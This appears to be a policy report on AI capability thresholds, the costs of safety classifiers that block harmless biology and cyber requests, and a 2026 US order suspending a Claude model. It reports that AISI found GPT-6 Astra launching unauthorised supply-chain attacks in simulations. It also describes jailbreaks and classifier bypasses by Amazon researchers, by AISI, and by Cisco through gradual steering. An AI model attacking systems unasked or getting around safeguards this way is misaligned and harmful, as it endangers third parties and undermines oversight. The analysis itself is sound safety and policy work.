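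The trial would probably have missed a moderate effect. With 5 completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a statistically significant difference, but if AI had doubled the chance of finishing, only about 10 would be expected. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

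The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of people to finish with the internet and 40.4% with AI, far more than actually did. At the actual completion rate, by a standard calculation, the trial would have needed about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated uplift on a typical task at about 1.42 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that AI helped at all. The estimate for the whole core sequence is 1.32, so there is no sign that a small advantage on each task multiplies into a large one over several. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the planned one, but the other statistical models they tried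 gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

If the uncertainty about the 1.42 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 1.5% chance that the true uplift was above Anthropic's limit of 2.8. The comparison is loose because Anthropic applied the limit to written plans. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 1%, and the safeguards would still have been worth having. If it is only nine times as bad, the break-even probability is 10%, and they would not.

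It is still undecided whether the biology alarms for the models of mid-2025 were false, but the evidence leans that way. That evidence would be stronger if the trial by Hong and colleagues had resembled an attack more closely. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it did at the bench. A determined group might also work for much longer than the trial's eight weeks of four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

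### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One reading of the trial is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that no chatbot can teach. If so, better models will not help novices much either, and the precautions will look premature for years. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this reading in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, by examining the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

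Rodriguez and colleagues looked at a task that the AI group finished less often than the internet group. Participants began by choosing components and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as requesting the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so practical skill looked like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used the right components and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the earlier count.

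If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that the models' mistakes kept a good number of people in the AI group from finishing. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, though they have not run one.

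Novices also fail to make full use of a model's abilities. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a test of virology troubleshooting, while leading experts scored 22%. The latest models on their own scored 55% to 61%. If novices cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, they will miss some of the gain from a better model.

### Biology with the models of 2026

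*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended, when Anthropic was releasing Claude Opus 4.6. A null result for the older models is weak evidence about whether safeguards are premature on the newer ones. Suppose uplift was 1.42 in the middle of the trial and grew by 10% a month, a rate invented for illustration. It would pass 2.8 in a little over seven months, at about the time Hong and colleagues published. If it grew by 2% a month, it would take almost three years. A single trial can't distinguish these cases, because estimating a growth rate requires at least two measurements.

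According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In the trial that summer, novices who could use it gained little or nothing that Hong and colleagues could measure. The high benchmark score was a poor guide to practical help, so developers should discount the scores of later models too. How much to discount them is a matter of judgement until someone repeats the trial.

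There is little evidence on the 2026 models so far. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus, using either the company's new Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A comparison between two models cannot establish that, since similar scores could mean that both help or that neither does. The company also acknowledges that the sample was small and included a significant outlier, which is another reason not to draw conclusions from the trial. It has begun laboratory trials but has not reported results.

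Computer-based tests also give a mixed picture. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) measures whether a model can plan a complete piece of routine molecular biology. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% and left 14 of 50 planning tasks unsolved even after ten attempts at each. Its failures often came from poor reasoning about the experiment and rarely from missing knowledge, so its plans still need expert review, which a novice attacker would not have. AI can help novices much more on narrower questions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks.

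Each of these tests covers only part of the path to a weapon. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says that the end-to-end risk is "really hard to test" and that researchers rely on snapshots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* attempted to estimate risk from laboratory results by surveying forecasters. They thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Whether the biology alarm was false for the 2026 models is undecided, and there is less evidence either way than for their predecessors.

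### Cyber: later tests went the other way

OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly describe what a model can do by itself, so evaluators can check them without recruiting novices. In April and May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two companies' models could complete its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second to do so, after Claude Mythos Preview.

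The trend was also accelerating. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not say whether this was a one-off jump.

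These results support OpenAI's judgement in February, when it took precautions for GPT-5.3-Codex, that its models were reaching the High threshold. They do not show that GPT-5.3-Codex itself had reached it, because the models that completed the network attack came later, so it is still unknown whether that alarm was false. If it was, it was probably only about three months early, and safeguards built for GPT-5.3-Codex were ready when GPT-5.5 came out.

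RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* offers some evidence on the other side. In a randomised trial between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted hacking challenges with or without AI, and RAND found limited evidence that AI improved their performance. However, participants used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which predate GPT-5.3-Codex. The trial also measured help to people, whereas a model can also meet OpenAI's definition by running attacks on its own. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK government's technology department (DSIT) and cyber security centre (NCSC), calls the latest models a "step-change" in cyber capability, but warns more generally that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of the real world.

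The August alarm for GPT-6 Astra has the strongest support of any. OpenAI confirmed it, and the security firm Irregular also tested the model on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, and a gain of that size does not by itself show that Astra meets the definition of Critical, which concerns well-defended targets. But the gain does make it hard to believe that OpenAI's tests merely overstated an ordinary improvement.

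On 28 September AISI also reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This finding concerns what the model tends to do, so it cannot confirm that Astra reached a threshold defined by ability. But it makes a missed danger more serious, because a capable model that attacks without being asked can do harm even when no user intends any. Classifiers that block dangerous requests from users would not prevent such attacks. The isolation and monitoring that OpenAI imposed on its own use of Astra in August are aimed at them more directly.

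## Observation of deployed models: what the safeguards cost

Most people encounter a capability threshold only when a safety classifier interrupts their work. Part of the harm from an alarm, true or false, is therefore that classifiers block harmless work. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some information about this since 2025, nearly all from their own tests.

### How a safety classifier works

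Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds a classifier. Staff write a constitution, which is a list of rules that separates restricted from permitted content. They use these rules to create training data, then train a small model on that data. If the classifier detects restricted content in a request or an answer, the system stops the main model. With Claude Fable 5, the system then sends the request to a less capable model and tells the user, a process Anthropic calls a fallback.

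The rules are hard to write because much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used to help or to harm. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People with harmful aims also know how to present their work as ordinary research, and a classifier can only analyze what they write.

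Anthropic therefore blocks more than the requests it thinks are dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's cyber classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as a request to find security flaws, and a further band of probably harmless requests, which the company calls the safety margin. This margin plays the same role for single requests as the gap between trigger and threshold does for a capability test. It catches harmful requests that look slightly more innocent than usual. Many jailbreaks also shift the boundary only a little, so the answers they release tend to come from the margin and do no damage.

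Safety margins in deployed classifiers have grown. The classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 targeted long sequences of help with weapons, not single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic did not report the rate at which they blocked harmless requests. A year later, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin for cyber requests than any previous launch had.

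### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 95% of those and 0.5% of the harmless ones. On average, it blocks 9.5 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about 0.2% of the requests it blocks are harmful, because there are about 100,000 harmless requests for each harmful one.

The classifier is still worth having if letting a harmful request through is more than about 526 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That ratio is easy to defend when the harmful request might contribute to a biological weapon and the harmless one is a question about a blood test. Widening the margin is harder to justify. If a wider margin catches 99% of harmful requests but flags 5% of harmless ones, it catches 0.4 more harmful requests per million and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 112,500 for each extra catch.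 A developer choosing how wide to make the margin should use that last figure, because the average number of harmless requests blocked per catch is far lower and understates the effect of widening the margin.

Counting single requests can also understate how well a classifier works. If a weapons project needs 20 restricted answers and the classifier has an independent 50% chance of catching each request, an attacker has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 without setting it off. But the chances may not be independent. An attacker with a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers, may get all 20 as easily as one. A narrow classifier that resists such techniques could therefore protect better than a wide one that does not, and would block far fewer harmless requests.

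### Claude Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered only to a few trusted partners. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported at launch that questions about cybersecurity and biology would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

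Anthropic intentionally blocked almost every biology request. It said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, which is a stronger claim than being unable to rule it out. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could separate harmless biology requests from harmful ones, and it says waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

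Compared with that delay, the broad block left biologists no worse off, since they would not have had Fable 5 either way, and it gave everyone else the model sooner. The argument is weaker if Anthropic could have had a precise classifier ready by June. It had been running biology classifiers for a year and, once Fable 5 was out, needed only several weeks to rewrite the constitution, consult internal and external experts, and retrain. Starting earlier would have taken staff from other work, but it would have spared biology users much of the disruption.

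On 7 August Anthropic announced that the new classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Users asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology could expect far fewer interruptions, and clinicians would get more help. Anthropic did not say how many requests had been falling back, but if the launch classifier blocked nearly all biology requests and the tests resembled real use, about 15% still fell back in August. It also follows that, two months after launch, Anthropic was willing to answer most of the biology requests it had blocked at first. Users had the broad classifier for only about 40 days of that time, because a US government order led Anthropic to suspend the model from 12 June until 1 July.

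Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional research or drug development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version on 1 September, describes the same 85% as a cut in blocks on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about life sciences research and development still went to Anthropic's Opus models.

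The figure misses these users because Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier flags content that the rules do not restrict. The rules do restrict virology, so when the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about a virus, Anthropic counts the classifier as having worked, even though the researcher loses the answer. A developer could therefore reduce its false positives to zero without answering any more of virologists' legitimate questions.

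The loss to them may be large. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly 50% worked across 12 targets, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical. Fable 5.1 sends such requests to Opus models, and Anthropic gives no rate for those models, so the loss could be much smaller than these numbers suggest.

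### Claude Fable 5 and cybersecurity

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers after the launch over safeguards that rerouted questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but thought its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

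Later that month Anthropic made the cyber classifier stricter, after researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The new classifier blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic said it would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The stricter classifier probably had little security benefit. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. An attacker could therefore have got the same help elsewhere, so the block inconvenienced programmers while keeping almost nothing from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, since it was trying to get its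 model back on the market, but outsiders could check the claim because most of the eight models were publicly available. The classifier's main benefit may have been that it helped bring Fable 5 back.

By September Anthropic was loosening the safeguards again. It said that people using Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards of Fable 5.1. Part of that drop comes from a change in the rules rather than from fewer mistakes by the classifier. Anthropic now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in software, so some requests it had previously meant to block no longer trigger an intervention. Fable 5.1 still hands off requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's own systems), writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws, all of which are ordinary work for security professionals.

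One pair of results comes close to directly measuring how much safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming ability, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model, scored 60.9%. The safeguards apparently lowered the model's score by about 5 points, or roughly one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Some of that gap may be chance, and a benchmark may contain more security-related tasks than a typical day's programming. But anyone with access to both versions of a model could run the same comparison on any set of harmless tasks, and few other public figures allow that.

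### Hidden safeguards and an apology

At launch Fable 5 also had a safeguard designed to give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic.

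AI researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" that he was losing access to the best models for his work, and in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, argued that the limits would obstruct people who develop AI for medical research. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible. It said users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

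At 0.03%, the restriction would affect 300 of every million requests, far fewer than the 5,000 in the base-rate example. It caused so much anger partly because users couldn't tell which answers it had weakened, so they had reason to doubt every answer about AI development. Hiding a safeguard also makes its mistakes harder for the model's developer to find. A user who sees a notice can report it, rephrase the request or switch to another model, but one who gets a poor answer without explanation will probably blame the model. The average over all traffic also understates the effect on the people affected. If AI developers send 1% of all requests and all the affected requests are theirs, the restriction affects 3% of their requests.

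### Rerouting in Codex

OpenAI used fallbacks four months earlier, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says automated monitors look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. The company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number. It accepted that legitimate requests, including some unrelated to security, would sometimes set off the monitors.

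At first, OpenAI applied many of its checks to whole accounts, and planned to move to checking single requests in most cases. A heavy user who sends 200 harmless requests a day to a classifier that flags 0.5% of them will set it off about once a day. If the check applies to single requests, that user gets one answer from a weaker model. If a flag counts against the account, the user may lose the better model altogether until they prove their identity. At the start, only an early version of OpenAI's command-line tool showed users a notice when the system had rerouted them, although programmers could find the responding model in their logs.

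When a safeguard reroutes requests to an older model, legitimate users and attackers both lose only what the newer model adds. If GPT-5.3-Codex was hardly more dangerous than its predecessors, as some of its test scores suggest, rerouting security requests to GPT-5.2 did little harm to researchers' security work and prevented little misuse. Refusing the requests outright would also have denied researchers the help GPT-5.2 could still give.

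### What the published figures measure

The companies' figures look comparable but describe different things:

| Published figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 85% fewer (Fable 5, August 2026) | Fall in biology fallbacks since launch, in Anthropic's tests | How many requests fall back |
| 60% fewer (Fable 5.1, September 2026) | Average fall in cyber interventions per Claude Code session | How much of the fall comes from looser rules |
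| Over 99% (Fable 5, June 2026) | Share of cases in which the classifier blocks one reported bypass | How many harmless requests it blocks |
| 0.03% (Fable 5, June 2026) | Estimated share of all traffic that the hidden limits affect | How many of those requests were harmless |
| "Very small portion" (GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026) | Expected share of traffic rerouted to GPT-5.2 | A number |

None of these figures is the share of harmless requests that a classifier blocks, which is 0.5% in the base-rate example. A percentage cut is especially hard to use without a starting point, because an 85% cut from 10% of requests still leaves 1.5% blocked, which is more than a constant rate of 1%.

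A developer could publish a better figure without revealing how its classifier works. It could give outside experts a random sample of blocked requests, with personal details removed. If they judged 2 of 1,000 harmful, the true share would lie between about 0.02% and 0.7%. That range is wide, but even at its upper end, more than 99% of blocked requests would be harmless. Finding the harmful requests that a classifier misses is much harder, because they are scattered among a vast number of harmless ones.

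### The hantavirus outbreak

In the most worrying reported case of a wrong block, Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. This second-hand account does not name the model, say how long the problem lasted or show that it delayed the outbreak response.

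The dates suggest that Fable 5 was not to blame. Stobbe (2026), in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*, was covering the outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius by 9 May, a month before Fable 5 came out. Unless the interference happened much later, it came from an older Claude model with narrower safeguards. Stobbe also reports that experts were already criticising the CDC as absent and unprepared, so blocked requests were probably not its main problem.

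Even so, counting blocked requests is a flawed measure because it treats them all as equally valuable. If one of the 5,000 blocked harmless requests comes from someone fighting an outbreak and is worth 10,000 ordinary ones, blocking it triples the total loss. Such requests are rare, and they look suspicious for the same reason they are valuable, because they ask for detail about a dangerous pathogen. A developer that tunes its classifier on everyday traffic may never notice them.

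OpenAI's executives have reportedly been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. Answering them also carries risks. According to Digital Trends, hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model, and experts who examined some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved. Cisco researchers also got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. When persistent users can get past a safeguard that easily, it mostly burdens people who give up at the first block, who tend to be honest users.

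### Trusted access and who it leaves out

Trusted access is the obvious remedy for blocked professionals, and base rates support it. If vetting reduces harmful requests from 10 per million to 1 per million, the classifier in the earlier example would block more than 5,000 harmless requests from vetted users for each harmful one it caught, ten times as many as without vetting.

OpenAI set up such a programme, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals verify their identity online, companies can apply for a whole team, and researchers who need even fewer restrictions can ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive security work, and admitted that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work". Its biology programme, the *Life Science Research Special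 Access Program*, is more selective. It is for select institutions with service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. Here, too, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

Anthropic runs separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. By 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5 came out, it had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme, which it developed with the US government. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic was working to include others in the US and abroad.

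The people with the fewest alternatives are often the last to get access through these programmes. An independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, a small laboratory may have no service agreement, and a scientist outside the United States had no route to Mythos 5.1 in September, however good their credentials. Users must also do the work of applying. Someone facing an emergency cannot wait for approval, so the CDC would have benefited only if Anthropic had vetted it before the outbreak. Loosening a classifier for selected accounts also gives attackers a reason to steal those accounts.

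Vetting is also hard because knowing who someone is does not reveal their intentions. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* describes five cases in which Anthropic suspected that researchers had links to a government or military in a country it had banned, or were hiding their identity or location. One group wanted help with a grant application for work that would repeatedly mutate chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to make it more infectious. Another was studying how to make bird flu more damaging to mammals. Anthropic closed the accounts, although it had found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to do harm and accepted that the research might have been beneficial.

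That was a reasonable decision, but if Anthropic could not tell whether the requests were harmful after investigating them, nobody can calculate an exact error rate for a classifier that has to judge similar requests immediately. Any published rate for dual-use biology will depend on who labels the examples and how they treat doubtful ones.

### Staff, security and privacy

Anthropic said that in the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by transferring people from various teams. It did not say how many people it moved or what they had been doing, so outsiders can't tell whether other safety work suffered. After the June suspension, it also promised a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and dedicated teams and computing power for joint work with the government. Part of that spending is a response to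 the government's intervention and would be hard to attribute to the model's abilities alone.

Security spending can be useful even if the alarm that prompted it was false. To limit how fast data could leave the systems that store its model weights, Anthropic had to learn how data moved out of them. Anthropic says this improved its general ability to detect and respond to intrusions. It published no budget, so the cost and value of the improvement are both uncertain.

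Safeguards also reduce customers' privacy, because a developer that wants to find misuse after the event has to store what people write. Customers had complained about data retention, and Anthropic set out to address this with Fable 5.1. It worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn, and until it was ready let eligible customers use the model without data retention. Anthropic therefore temporarily weakened one safeguard to reduce the burden on large businesses, while professional biologists outside its access programme were still waiting for relief.

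### Which costs belong to a false alarm

To estimate *F*, the extra loss from a false alarm, it helps to ask how each cost would look if the alarm were true and if it were false:

| Cost | If the model has reached the threshold | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
| A virologist's harmless question goes to a weaker model | Hard to avoid without trusted access | Wasted |
| A patient's question about a blood test goes to a weaker model | Avoidable with a better classifier | Wasted |
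| Staff build and run the safeguards | Necessary | Wasted, apart from what later models can reuse |
| Users do not know that a safeguard weakened their answer | Avoidable | Avoidable |

If the alarm was false, all the blocking counts towards *F*, because a model below the threshold needed none of it. When the alarm is correct, the same blocking is a side effect of preventing harm, though a developer can still be at fault for blocking more than it had to. Much of what Fable 5's users complained about in June was this excess blocking. If Anthropic is right that the model could significantly help an attacker, its biology alarm was correct, and the classifier turned away patients and students because of imprecision that Anthropic later removed.

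The Codex rerouting could be part of the cost of a false alarm, since OpenAI has never established that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level. It was probably a small part, because most requests still went to the new model and GPT-5.2 answered the rest. The CDC case is harder to classify without knowing which model the researchers used. If Anthropic had restricted that model only because it could not rule out the danger, the researchers' lost work might also count toward *F*.

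Part of *F* is also smaller when the alarm is false. A model too weak in biology to help an attacker is often less useful to a biologist too, so less is lost by sending a question to a weaker model instead. Mythos 5.1's protein designs suggest that a drug developer can lose a great deal when a highly capable model is restricted. But a model can help trained researchers without helping novices, as may have been the case with ChatGPT agent. Blocking such a model deprives the researchers of real help and prevents little misuse by novices. False alarms do the most harm with models like this, and a developer can look for the pattern before launch by testing experts and novices separately.

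## Government action: orders and legal duties set off by capability claims

Governments can also raise an alarm about a model and legally require developers to respond. In June 2026 the US government used powers it had never before applied to an AI model to issue an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch. Laws in Europe and the United States also impose duties that depend on what a model can do, or on what its developer has promised to do about it.

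### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the model for trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. Amazon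 says only that governments often ask for its security advice and that it does not discuss those conversations.

Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites David Sacks, a presidential adviser, who wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

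Shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

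Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specifics. Officials may also have had older worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, while Anthropic was giving more organisations access to Mythos.

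In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and was not "based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was needed. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether it found anything that Amazon's report did not.

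### What the bypass showed

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass had unlocked no unusual capability, since all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. The company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

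Officials described something much more serious, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Axios' sources said Amazon had reached "portions" of that model and at least five other companies had called officials. These claims are hard to reconcile with Moussouris's reading, and the government has not published evidence that would settle the matter.

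The two sides also focused on different things, Anthropic on what the bypass had released and the government on the model behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set", and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. That is a capability threshold, although the government had published no definition of it or test for it. On this view, it does not matter that Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration, because nobody could get Mythos-level help from Haiku by breaking its safeguards.

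The government's view has some merit. One demonstration shows only the minimum a bypass can release, just as a test score shows only the minimum a model can do, and a more determined attacker might get further. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic disclosed this when it launched the model, but maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

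A small bypass is weak evidence that a large one exists, because testers find small ones in nearly every model. Suppose officials believed there was a 10% chance that attackers could badly break Fable 5's safeguards. Suppose also that testers find a small bypass in every badly protected model and in 95% of well protected ones. Finding one would then raise the chance from 10% to about 10.5%. If a 10.5% risk justified withdrawing the model on 12 June, a 10% risk almost certainly justified stopping the launch on 9 June. Amazon's report alone therefore does not explain the order well, and a better explanation would need evidence that the government has not made public.

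Whether this was a false alarm depends on the threshold. Nobody disputes that the underlying model, Mythos 5, is unusually dangerous, since Anthropic says it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. The dispute is over whether the public could reach those abilities through Fable 5, and most of the public evidence suggests that it could not. The case provides little evidence about inflated test scores, because no score prompted the order and the doubt was about the model's safeguards.

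CAISI's opinion would be the best evidence on the safeguards, since Kessler named it as the government's assessor. Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, reports that CAISI evaluated both the original and the updated versions. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the original safeguards deserved that description, the order looks like a mistake. But the public has only Anthropic's account of this verdict, which favours the company, and no figures for how often the safeguards failed.

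### Who bore the cost

Fable 5's users lost access to it from the evening of 12 June until 1 July. Mythos 5's users also lost their model, although the bypass had nothing to do with them. Anthropic had chosen these organisations, some of them in allied countries, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reports that security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Herrera and Nolan call the order an existential threat to the company.

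The officials who issued the order bore almost none of these costs but would have shared the blame for a major cyberattack, so their incentives are the reverse of a developer's. In the earlier example, the break-even probability was 1%. A company that counted only 1% of the harm from a missed danger would wait until the probability reached about 50%, while an official who counted only 1% of the cost of a false alarm would act at about 0.01%. Neither should decide alone, as one department did on 12 June.

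The order was also poorly targeted. CNAS lists several less drastic responses, starting with a patch for the specific bypass, then broader repairs to the safeguards, then access only for users who have proved their identity, with cutting off the public last. Within about two weeks, Anthropic did train a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique, though it also blocks more requests that are harmless. Officials would reply that they had asked for a fix first and that Anthropic had not taken them seriously.

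### How the order ended and what followed

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, work on standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use. It also committed to giving the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

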